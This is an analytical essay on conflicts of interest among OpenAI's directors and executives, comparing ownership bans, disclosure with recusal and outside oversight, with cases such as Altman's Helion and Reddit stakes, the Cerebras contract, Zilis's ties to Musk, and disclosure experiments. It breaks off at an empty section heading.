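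Charles Elson, founding director of the University of Delaware's centre for corporate governance, objected on grounds of loyalty: "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit." Elson applied this even to Doerr, who had stepped back from Kleiner Perkins's new investments more than seven years earlier. Doerr was still the firm's chair, so it still paid him and he owed it a duty. On this reasoning, a venture capitalist can't remove the conflict by leaving investment decisions to colleagues. A retired partner who only collects carried interest from old funds is a harder case, because the partner still receives money after the duty to the firm has ended.

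A director can also acquire a conflict without doing anything. Eric Schmidt ran Google while sitting on Apple's board, which became a problem when the two companies began to compete in smartphones, and he left the board in 2009. AI companies move into each other's markets quickly, so a lab with a ban would have to keep checking directors who had no conflict when they joined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar ban in its proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies' safety and security claims. The lead auditor would hold no direct equity in the company under audit and would disclose any indirect conflicts. Other people working on the audit could own shares if they disclosed them. The paper allows this because many of the best-qualified people own equity in AI companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Someone who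 had recently left a lab could still do a narrow piece of work as a subcontractor. The paper also points out that former employees of a private lab can't easily sell their shares at short notice.

The comparison with auditors fits the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee best, since they too examine evidence about a model and can stop its release. An equivalent rule would bar them from owning shares in OpenAI, and perhaps in a supplier that depends heavily on it, such as Cerebras. The comparison is weaker for stakes in rivals. An auditor with shares in the audited company gains by passing it, but a director with shares in a competitor gains by holding the lab back, so the main risk is that the director delays a safe model rather than lets an unsafe one through. Also, auditors are needed mainly for a trustworthy opinion, while a board may want some members who can negotiate with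 a chip company or find a new chief executive, and it might accept a small conflict to get them.

Elson concedes that competition is a matter of degree, and says the case for leaving grows with "the potential competition". A director whose company barely competes with the lab could presumably stay. But someone would then have to measure the competition, and neither Elson nor Minow suggested a threshold. The plan for auditors is a larger concession, since it would let people with shares do much of the work.

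The weakest premise is that a director without a stake will be objective. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the law professors Fan and Nguyen listed the conflicts they saw among OpenAI's past and present directors. The list included Hoffman's investments and D'Angelo's chatbot platform, Poe, but also some directors' beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Fan and Nguyen thought this might have influenced their decisions. The professors added that Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to Karnofsky and McCauley, had major ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

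Treating the beliefs as a conflict seems a little unfair. OpenAI's founders created a charity because they thought AI could go very well or very badly, and its directors should have views about that. But the list suggests that people would keep arguing about who is objective even if a ban made every director sell their shares, because the directors would still have their convictions and friendships.

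### Keep the director, with disclosure and recusal

Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor article about Hoffman's departure, argued that a start-up can do better with a board that looks conflicted than with an inexperienced one. Albergotti compared what OpenAI lost by letting Hoffman go with what Hoffman could have gained by leaking secrets or sabotaging OpenAI, and thought Hoffman had little to gain. Inflection seemed to Albergotti a very different kind of company from OpenAI, Hoffman wasn't running it day to day, and its failure wouldn't have materially affected his wealth or reputation.

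The loss of Hoffman looked large because he had founded companies, funded many others and seen how people settle disputes among managers. Albergotti also thought Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent Altman's firing.

It is reasonable to consider a director's wealth, since a million dollars in shares could easily sway a professor and mean nothing to a billionaire. But Albergotti considered only what would happen if Inflection failed. If a director owns 5% of a start-up worth $1 billion, the $50 million stake may be a tiny part of the director's fortune. If the start-up grows to $500 billion, the same 5% is worth $25 billion. Venture capitalists invest in the hope of such growth. A test based on personal wealth would also be most lenient with the richest investors, who tend to have the most stakes.

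Albergotti also counted Hoffman's optimism about AI as a qualification, and contrasted it with the fears of directors such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. That optimism has nothing to do with conflicts of interest, and someone who thought the board was right to worry about the technology would count it against Hoffman.

David Berger, a partner at the Silicon Valley law firm Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that companies often invite these directors onto their boards because they know the industry well. The company then has to decide whether avoiding the risk is worth losing that knowledge, and whether it trusts the director not to misuse what they learn. Berger also said many people in Silicon Valley think everyone gains when knowledge spreads between companies, and California has strong laws against noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival.

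The comparison with noncompete agreements only partly supports Berger. An engineer who moves to a competitor has stopped working for the first company, whereas a director with a rival stake is serving one company while profiting from another. Spreading knowledge also benefits the whole industry but harms the lab that loses its secrets. An ordinary company has no reason to accept that harm for the industry's sake. OpenAI might, because its charity exists to benefit everyone, and if a competitor learns a better safety test from an OpenAI director, that probably helps the mission. The charity should be much more worried about spreading a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

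Douglas Chia, a senior fellow at Rutgers Law School's corporate governance centre, said that boards usually handle such conflicts by having the director disclose the interest and then deciding what to do about it. The board can ask the director to leave the board or give up the other role, but more often it lets the director keep both roles and step out of the discussion and the vote when the conflict "really comes into play". Altman wrote in November 2023 that D'Angelo had similarly been open about the potential conflict, recused himself when appropriate and offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary.

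This approach is attractive because it is flexible. Under a ban, the company loses a director as soon as the two businesses compete, even if the overlap never affects anything important. A board that relies on disclosure can keep the director and ask them to leave later if the competition becomes serious.

Its supporters concede that it has several problems. Berger named monopolies and bubbles as two dangers of having the same people on many boards, and said the very rich can lose touch with the world outside their own. Chia acknowledged the objection that a director who sits out a vote still knows confidential things about both companies. Chia also warned of lawsuits if the company later buys the rival, and said shareholders very rarely vote a director out. OpenAI's charity has no shareholders, so its directors can't be removed that way at all.

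Disclosure is the weakest point of the case, because the other directors can't manage an interest they don't know about. *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (Business Today, April 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the directors who removed Altman in 2023. They were uneasy about how little they knew of his start-up investments, and some thought the lack of proper disclosures made the conflicts impossible to assess.

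Toner, one of those directors, testified the following month in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's managers routinely left the board uninformed, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). That part of the testimony was about company news, not investments. But if directors don't hear about the launch of their own organisation's main product, they probably can't keep track of a chief executive's stakes in some 400 companies. The trial did not settle whether Toner's account was right. The jury rejected the lawsuit because Musk had filed it too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

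Disclosure works best with directors who volunteer information, as Altman says D'Angelo did, but those directors probably need the least oversight.

### Let people outside the board check the decision

Not For Private Gain is a coalition of lawyers and campaigners, including a former OpenAI employee, that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Under the terms California and Delaware negotiated, most of the company's directors must be independent. They can't be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". This test is broad enough to cover a stake in a rival. But the company's board decides who passes, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the board might read the test too narrowly.

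The coalition's worry makes sense whether a lab bans stakes in rivals or merely asks directors to disclose them, because someone still has to decide what counts as a rival. Fan and Nguyen, for example, describe Poe as a competitor of OpenAI, while D'Angelo has presented it as more of a collaborator. If D'Angelo's fellow directors make the decision, they have reasons to be lenient, since they work with him and may need the same favour when someone questions their own investments.

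Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its standard for director independence, the names of the directors who meet it, and the members of the committees that only independent directors may join. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. The board would still decide which directors meet the standard, but the attorneys general and the public could see how it had applied the test. Paul Christiano, one of the two directors who serve only the nonprofit, took a similar view of OpenAI's safety work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

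Critics often combine two complaints that need different remedies. The first is that nearly the same people run the charity and the company. A director on both boards has to keep track of which organization they are serving. If most of these directors come to care mainly about the company, the charity's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little.

One view is that the remedy is to appoint more directors who serve only the nonprofit. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, said in a November 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, that he would have preferred about two people to serve on both the nonprofit and company boards, with everyone else on only one. The attorneys general instead required at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit. Christiano's appointment met that minimum.

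The other complaint is about what directors own and run elsewhere, including the stakes in Cerebras and Helion and Taylor's company, Sierra. Not For Private Gain added that the two bank executives who joined in July 2026 both run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to have profiles on its website. The proposed remedies are disclosure, published decisions and sometimes an investigation. Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked California's attorney general to examine the Cerebras contract and make OpenAI produce documents about the alleged conflicts, according to The Sacramento Bee.

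Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that several state attorneys general also asked the SEC to scrutinise the conflicts before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The House Oversight Committee is looking more generally at how nonprofits audit and handle conflicts when they invest in companies. The SEC could require OpenAI to disclose more to investors, and the committee could embarrass it, but neither chooses OpenAI's directors.

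Directors' investments in other AI companies and their seats on both boards are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. A director who serves only the nonprofit could own a large part of Anthropic, while one who sits on both boards could keep all their savings in government bonds. *OpenAI Report Card* discusses both complaints under a single grade for board governance, which makes it hard to tell what OpenAI would have to do to improve. In a third complaint, published by the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI says that Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives raise questions about whether Microsoft hand-picked the board. This complaint is about who chooses directors, so it would need a separate remedy.

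The coalition concedes that the final terms were a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. Whitmer accepted that related organisations often share directors, and that this can reduce friction if the directors take both roles seriously. Whitmer thought the usual disclosure and recusal were "probably not enough" for OpenAI, but admitted that outsiders didn't know whether anyone had recused themselves from the vote on the restructuring. This uncertainty makes it hard to criticise particular directors and is a good reason to want the records published.

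The weakest premise is that directors who answer only to the mission would make better decisions. The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter doubt this in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). They studied companies where people not chosen by investors can sacrifice profits for a social purpose. Such guardians answer to nobody, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. People usually fear that these guardians will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much.

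Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

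Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing. OpenAI's directors acted at least partly for the mission and put the investors' money at risk. Altman came back, all but one of the directors who had fired him left the board, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left the company to start potential competitors.

Two companies are not much evidence, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

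Their objection applies much more to adding directors who serve only the nonprofit than to publishing standards. Such directors would make the board less influenced by the company's interests, but they would not be answerable to anyone. Investors can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation owns 26% of the shares, removing a director without its support would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Investors have no vote on the Foundation's own board. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least give the attorneys general something to enforce.

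### The four disputed questions

Take again the director who owns 2% of a competing lab. Minow and Elson would probably tell the director to sell the shares or leave. Albergotti and Berger would want to know how much the money matters to the director and what OpenAI would lose. Not For Private Gain would ask who had cleared the director and where the public could read the reasons. A lab could satisfy the coalition and still adopt either of the other two rules, so the third view competes with them less than it first appears to. The disagreement that remains comes down to four questions:

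1. Does recusal contain the conflict? Minow's argument depends on AI running through nearly everything a board discusses. If a lab could reliably separate the decisions that affect a rival's value from those that don't, the case for a ban would be much weaker.
2. How many people would a ban exclude? It might rule out only founders and executives of competing labs, or also every partner in a venture capital firm with AI investments. A ban on owning any AI shares at all would reach most people with a pension.
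3. Do boards need directors who invest in AI? Albergotti and Berger showed that investors know useful things. They didn't show that a lab couldn't learn the same things from researchers, retired executives or paid advisers.
4. Who should decide that a director is independent? The candidates include the company's board, the directors who serve only the nonprofit, and the attorneys general. Each of them would need to know what the director owns, and would need some reason to be strict.

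## Whether stepping out of decisions contains the conflict

Recusal works fairly well when a director's interest affects one contract and the director stays out of the entire negotiation and the vote, but it works badly when the director owns part of a competitor, because almost anything the lab does can affect the competitor. The public evidence is mostly about contracts. Much of it comes from the April and May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Altman, Brockman and a former director, Shivon Zilis, testified about their outside interests.

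No court decided whether they had handled those interests properly. A nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (WMOT, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The testimony is still valuable because opposing lawyers could challenge it, but each side chose its documents to win a case, and Musk owns a competing lab.

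### How recusal works and how it fails

Suppose a director of a lab owns shares in a chip company, and the lab's managers want to buy its chips. A careful recusal goes like this:

1. The director tells the board about the shares, what they are worth, and any part the director has played in the talks so far.
2. The other directors decide whether the shares could sway the director, and list the matters the director must stay out of.
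3. The director leaves the room for the discussion, stops receiving papers about the deal, and takes no part in the negotiations.
4. The remaining directors compare the offer with what other suppliers could provide, then vote.
5. The minutes record the interest, when the director left, and how everyone else voted.

The IRS's sample policy is laxer about leaving, since it lets the director make a presentation first.

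All of this depends on the board knowing about the shares. A director might hide them, might own them through a fund without realising it, or might have bought into a software start-up that later began designing chips. Altman has invested in some 400 companies, and OpenAI keeps entering new businesses, so a list of conflicts that was complete in January could be missing something important by June.

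Leaving the room also doesn't remove what the director already knows. Suppose the board agrees in March to cut prices in June, and in April the director learns that a start-up in their own portfolio is about to launch a competing product. The director can stay out of every later discussion but will still know about the price cut. This is a problem even if the director never leaks anything. If the start-up's founder asks whether to launch in May or July, the director must respond, and even refusing to answer may reveal something.

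Recusal becomes impractical when the interest touches nearly every decision, which was Minow's objection to using it at AI companies. It also leaves fewer people to decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has only four members, so if two of them had to recuse themselves, the other two would decide whether to stop a dangerous model.

### What a lab's directors decide

The table shows how two directors might gain or lose from a lab's main decisions. One owns shares in a supplier or customer, and the other owns shares in a rival.

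| Decision | Shares in a supplier or customer | Shares in a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Usually a small effect, though a popular model needs more chips | The rival gains from a delay, or from knowing the date early |
| Setting prices | A customer gains from low prices | The rival gains from high prices |
| Buying chips | A supplier gains from a large order | The rival may want the same chips |
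| Acquiring a company | The director profits if the lab buys the company | The director profits if the lab buys the rival, or leaves a promising target for it |
| Assisting a safer project under OpenAI's Charter | A supplier loses orders if OpenAI stops competing | The rival may be the project that OpenAI assists |

A stake in a supplier or customer mostly matters for decisions that are separate agenda items, so the director can leave for those and stay for the rest, whereas a stake in a rival matters for all five.

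Model releases are probably the hardest decisions to deal with. A board might discuss a release for months as safety results come in, and a director's opinion about how much testing is enough could influence the date long before a vote. If a director who owned part of a rival argued for more testing, the other directors couldn't be sure the advice was sincere. They might then ignore good safety advice because of who gave it, so the conflict could do harm even if the director was honest.

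Acquisitions are harder to handle through recusal than they look, even with a named company and a price, because someone has to choose which companies to approach, often well before the board votes. If the director suggested the target, they have had most of their influence by the time they leave the room.

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to later agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A director with shares in the leading rival would profit if OpenAI kept this promise, while one with shares in a third lab might want OpenAI to find that the leader wasn't safe enough to deserve help.

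Recusal could keep such directors out of a final vote, but the board would first have to spend months judging how safe the other project was and how close it had come. The director who knew most about that project might well own part of it. Keeping the promise could also cost the Foundation much of the value of its own shares, so the rest of the board would be reluctant anyway. One or two interested directors could help keep the idea off the agenda, and so might not need to vote against it.

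### Altman's stakes in Helion and Reddit

The trial document on Altman's investments listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and gave the value of his stakes on December 31, 2025. According to Reuters, his stake in the fusion company Helion was worth $1.7 billion. He also had $633 million in the financial software company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. His Cerebras shares were worth $3.2 million, and he had already sold his stake in Reddit. The other four companies were the staff-management software maker Lattice, the device maker Humane, Software Applications, and Formation Bio.

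Helion is by far the most important of these, and Altman was involved with it before OpenAI existed. He was friends with its founders and invested in 2015, the year he became its chairman. In 2021 he provided $375 million of a $500 million funding round. According to GeekWire, he confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of the company.

Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024. OpenAI has never bought or received any power under the agreement, which Altman described as a way to have the opportunity to do so later. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

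Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what recusal had meant in practice. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This is a narrow recusal, because it left Altman free to suggest and recommend the deal. Helion had no revenue, and nobody had yet shown that fusion could produce power commercially. OpenAI's directors might never have considered the company if their chief executive hadn't brought it to them.

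Zilis was on the board when the proposal came up. According to the account of her testimony in Local News Matters (2026), the board knew that Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, and neither man voted. Zilis still thought the deal was "super out of left field" compared with others the board had considered. She saw it as a large gamble on unproven technology, and it worried her. Her testimony is useful because she was uneasy even though she agreed that neither man had voted. But Zilis is close to Musk and was at first a plaintiff alongside him in the lawsuit, so she may have had reasons to remember the deal unfavorably.

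Altman has a reasonable defence. He probably knew more about Helion than anyone else at OpenAI, and a board may want to hear from someone with that knowledge before it decides. Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from Helion starting in 2028, which suggests that a buyer could take the technology seriously without its chief executive owning a third of Helion.

The bigger difficulty is that the interest affected so much of Altman's job. He acknowledged that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and for years he chaired Helion's board at the same time. He couldn't have recused himself from energy altogether and still done the job. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the companies explored a larger deal. This ended his duties to Helion as a director, but he kept his shares.

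OpenAI's reported plan to invest in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion would have raised the paper value of its chief executive's shares by about $10 billion. The House Oversight Committee, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the proposed investment at roughly $500 million. At the $35 billion valuation, a one-third stake in Helion would have been worth about $11.7 billion, compared with the $1.65 billion that GeekWire gave for Altman's stake in late 2025. Some employees found the proposal so unnerving that they avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it, because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

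*Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Helion raised the money in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. That is less than half of the valuation in the reported plan, so OpenAI might have been overpaying. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an investment from OpenAI could have made Helion more valuable by bringing it a huge customer. If Altman still owns about a third of Helion, his stake is now worth around $5 billion, about three times the figure from the trial.

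Altman was more directly involved in a deal with Reddit. His stake was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. That May, OpenAI and Reddit agreed to a content partnership, which GeekWire described as a $200 million data deal. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board had decided to approve any final terms itself and that he had other people in the room. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

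Altman took part in the talks, so this was not much of a recusal. It was closer to an arrangement in which someone with an interest negotiates and people without one approve the result. Delaware law allows this if those people know what part the negotiator played. Altman said the agreement came out of a mediation that followed a threat to sue, and that the directors had wanted him involved because he knew the background best.

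But a board that approves final terms sees only the terms the negotiator obtained. It can't easily tell whether another negotiator would have got the same data for $150 million. Even if the price was right, the announcement might have lifted Reddit's shares. A 5% rise would have added $30 million to a $600 million stake. The board could have sent another executive to negotiate and let that person ask Altman for background.

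Altman may also have started talks with companies he had invested in. GeekWire cited a Wall Street Journal report that he approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. He invests in Stoke through his family office. A rule that takes effect only when the board votes would not cover such an approach.

### The Cerebras contract

Estimates of the size of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras differ by a factor of two. Reuters put it at $10 billion in its trial report, a figure that seems to come from Bloomberg's January article, *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The companies hadn't disclosed the terms, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the deal was worth more than $10 billion. Under the deal, Cerebras would supply 750 megawatts of computing power in stages through 2028.

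Cerebras then filed to go public, and Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) put the OpenAI deal at $20 billion. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* also gave $20 billion and tied it to a base commitment of 750 megawatts. So the lower figure and the $20 billion figure appear to describe the same computing power. The $20 billion figure is the better one because it comes from coverage of the company's own filing, while the lower one came from unnamed people before the terms were public.

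The contract could transform Cerebras. At $20 billion, it is worth about 39 times the company's 2025 revenue of $510 million. Cerebras (2026) warned investors in its prospectus that it would suffer if OpenAI bought less or if Cerebras failed to meet its obligations to OpenAI. Axios reported that OpenAI may also receive up to 10% of Cerebras in return for its business, and wouldn't have to spend the full $20 billion to get a good part of that stake. OpenAI would then share in any rise in Cerebras's value, which slightly weakens the complaint that only insiders would benefit.

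If the contract raised the value of Cerebras by $10 billion, a director who owned 1% would gain $100 million, even if OpenAI paid a fair price.

Altman's stake was much smaller than that. If his $3.2 million of shares had tripled, he would have gained $6.4 million, which is very little for someone whose fortune Forbes put at $4 billion. His Helion stake, which critics usually list alongside the Cerebras one, was worth about 500 times as much and is far more likely to have influenced him.

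D'Angelo's position is harder to judge. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed D'Angelo, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors, but did not report how much D'Angelo owned or whether he stayed out of the decision. D'Angelo and Altman are the only directors whom critics have named as shareholders, so the board probably had enough other members to approve the contract properly. The minutes should show whether it did.

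Outsiders often can't check whether a director stepped out of a decision, even at a listed company. Meta told its shareholders in a 2023 filing that it had bought Within, a virtual-reality fitness company in which Andreessen's firm had invested, and that the relationship did not interfere with Andreessen's independent judgment. But as Meyer noted, Meta did not specify in the filing whether Andreessen had recused himself from the discussions and votes on the purchase. He had less than 3% of Within's equity, so the conflict may have been small.

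### Brockman's holdings

Brockman is OpenAI's president and no longer a director, but his case shows what happens when the person with the conflict runs the business. Khaleej Times reported in *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) that he owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. Glitchwire reported that Brockman and Altman both invested in 2017, the same year they pushed for a deal, and that neither told Musk, who was then on the board. Brockman said in court that the overlap "wasn't something on my mind".

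If that is right, the process failed at disclosure, and the other steps could not have helped. Brockman's answer is also quite believable. People who invest in many start-ups may not think of a small holding as a conflict, so a lab has good reason to ask regularly instead of waiting for them to mention it.

Glitchwire put Brockman's holding at about 78,000 Cerebras shares, worth $14.4 million at the IPO price. The shares closed their first day of trading at $311, which would make the holding worth about $24 million. But Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion. If a bad chip contract reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, he would lose about $300 million, more than ten times the value of his Cerebras shares. He therefore had a strong financial reason not to let OpenAI overpay.

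A director who owns shares in a supplier but none in OpenAI wouldn't have this counterweight, because their only financial interest in the contract would be on the supplier's side.

Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman, who in 2017 gave him a percentage of the Altman family office, then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, wrote in an email that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know that he would put it quite like that. Someone who owns part of Altman's family office is a poor choice to replace Altman in negotiations with a company that the office has invested in. If an executive has to step aside, the board needs to check whether the replacement has the same interest.

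### D'Angelo's and Taylor's companies

D'Angelo runs Quora, whose product Poe offers chatbots from several companies, including ones based on OpenAI's models. Quora is therefore a customer of OpenAI, and Poe competes with ChatGPT for people who want only one paid subscription. D'Angelo could easily leave a discussion about what Quora pays OpenAI, but new ChatGPT features might affect Poe more than a small price change would, and OpenAI's board discusses ChatGPT often.

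The main evidence about how D'Angelo managed his conflict is Altman's statement in November 2023 that D'Angelo recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave the board. D'Angelo had helped to fire Altman less than two weeks earlier, so Altman had no obvious personal reason to praise him. But D'Angelo was the only director involved in the firing who stayed on the board, and Altman needed to work with him. An offer to resign is a good sign, but it leaves the decision to colleagues who may find it awkward to accept.

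The statement doesn't identify any meetings D'Angelo left or who decided when he should leave. Without revealing commercial secrets, OpenAI could publish a short list of the subjects a director has agreed to avoid.

Taylor's company, Sierra, sells AI agents that handle customer service for other businesses. *OpenAI Report Card* treats Sierra's status as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" as self-dealing, which seems too strong without evidence that Sierra got special terms. Taylor's position is better compared to Hoffman's with Tome, the presentation start-up. A competitor of Sierra that also buys from OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether Sierra hears about new models first, and Taylor can't disprove this by leaving the room during a vote on Sierra's contract.

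Taylor's role as chair creates another problem, because a chair usually helps set the board's agenda and handles other directors' conflicts. When the conflict is Taylor's own, someone else has to do both, and the board should choose that person in advance. If OpenAI starts selling its own customer service agents, Sierra will become a rival, and Taylor would have to leave many more discussions.

### Zilis and the information that reached Musk

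Most of this evidence concerns suppliers and customers. Poe and Sierra overlap with OpenAI's products, but they are not competing labs. Nor are Helion, Stripe, Retro or Cerebras, the four companies on Altman's list in which his stakes are valuable or well documented. The trial's main evidence about a rival concerned Zilis, whose conflict came from her work for Musk and her relationship with him, not from shares.

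Zilis began as an unpaid adviser to OpenAI and later worked for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That year, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Musk wanted her to stay close and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI staff to Tesla.

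Altman later invited Zilis to join the board, and she served from 2020 to 2023. She had twins with Musk in 2021, under a confidentiality agreement. She told Altman and Brockman about the twins in July 2022, after a media outlet said it was about to publish the story. The board considered whether she could stay and decided she could. Brockman testified that Zilis had described her relationship with Musk as platonic.

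Zilis denied passing on information while she was a director, saying she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk after she joined the board. When a lawyer asked whether funnelling information to Musk had been part of her job there, she answered "Certainly not", California Insider reported. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to messages that appeared to show her keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI also alleged that Zilis knew about Musk's plan for a competing company before the public did.

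The text about keeping information flowing is strong evidence about 2018, but it came two years before Zilis became a director. OpenAI also had a legal reason to emphasise how much Musk knew. It argued that he had known about its for-profit plans all along, which would make it harder for him to claim he had discovered the change late. Zilis and Musk had the opposite interest. The jury's verdict on timing does not show what Zilis told Musk as a director.

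Zilis's votes don't suggest that she was acting for Musk. She voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, which Musk heavily criticised. That vote could have reassured a board worried only about biased votes, but the serious risk was that a competitor would learn the board's plans. Recusal would have reduced that risk only if it kept her out of nearly every discussion Musk might want to know about.

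Zilis resigned when Musk's new AI company became widely known. She wrote to a friend that "there is nothing to be done" when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and will recruit from OpenAI. She didn't think leaving the room for a few agenda items would be enough. Hoffman also left the board in 2023, although people disagree about how voluntary that was. Both cases support Minow's view that a director with a close tie to a competing lab should give up the seat.

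The cases of Zilis and Hoffman are less useful for judging passive investors. Zilis worked for Musk and had children with him, and Hoffman had co-founded Inflection. A director who merely owned 1% of Anthropic would have no job there and no obvious person to pass secrets to, but would still profit if OpenAI did badly. The trial did not produce a case in which such a director stayed on the board and tried to manage the conflict by recusal, so we can't tell from it whether recusal works for passive investors.

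### Experiments on disclosure

Psychologists have tested whether disclosure alone makes biased advice less harmful. The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who had examined the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high.

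Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure therefore made the advice worse. The guessers who knew about the conflict allowed for some bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure.

The researchers suggested two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also make advisers feel freer to pursue their own interests, because the other person has had fair warning.

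Later studies found that disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but could feel more obliged to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private or change their minds later. This is a good reason to make a conflicted director leave before the others begin to talk, and perhaps to delay the vote to another day.

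Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive to mislead. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased. A lab might see the same effect if directors sold conflicting investments to avoid listing them every year. That would be much less likely with a founder's stake, which the director may be unable or unwilling to sell.

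*Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (Anna Rose and colleagues, 2014) is the closest test to a boardroom. It gave experienced corporate directors a hypothetical case in which cutting research spending would help the chief executive earn a bonus. Directors were more willing to make the cut when the case described them as the chief executive's friends, and disclosing the friendship to shareholders made them more willing still. The study concerns friendship, not investments, but it suggests that professional directors have the problem too.

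None of these experiments closely resembles OpenAI's situation. The coin guessers were dealing with strangers over small sums and had nobody else to ask. A board works with the same people for years and can hire its own experts, so it should be better at spotting bad advice. Most of the experiments also tested disclosure without recusal. When a director actually steps out of a decision, the others no longer have to work out how much to discount that director's advice.

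They are most relevant when someone discloses an interest and then argues for the deal. That is roughly what happened with Helion in late 2022, when the directors knew about Altman's stake and he vouched for the company. The coin experiment suggests that the directors may not have discounted his enthusiasm enough, even if it was sincere. They could have asked a fusion scientist with no shares in Helion for a second opinion before going further.

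## How many people a ban would exclude in Silicon Valley

Recusal works badly for a director with a stake in a competing lab, so a lab might prefer to keep people with such stakes off its board. AI investments are now so common in Silicon Valley that a ban could leave hardly any suitable candidates, depending on how the lab words it. The broadest wording would exclude almost anyone with a pension, while the narrowest would exclude perhaps a few hundred people.

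### Investors who back both OpenAI and Anthropic

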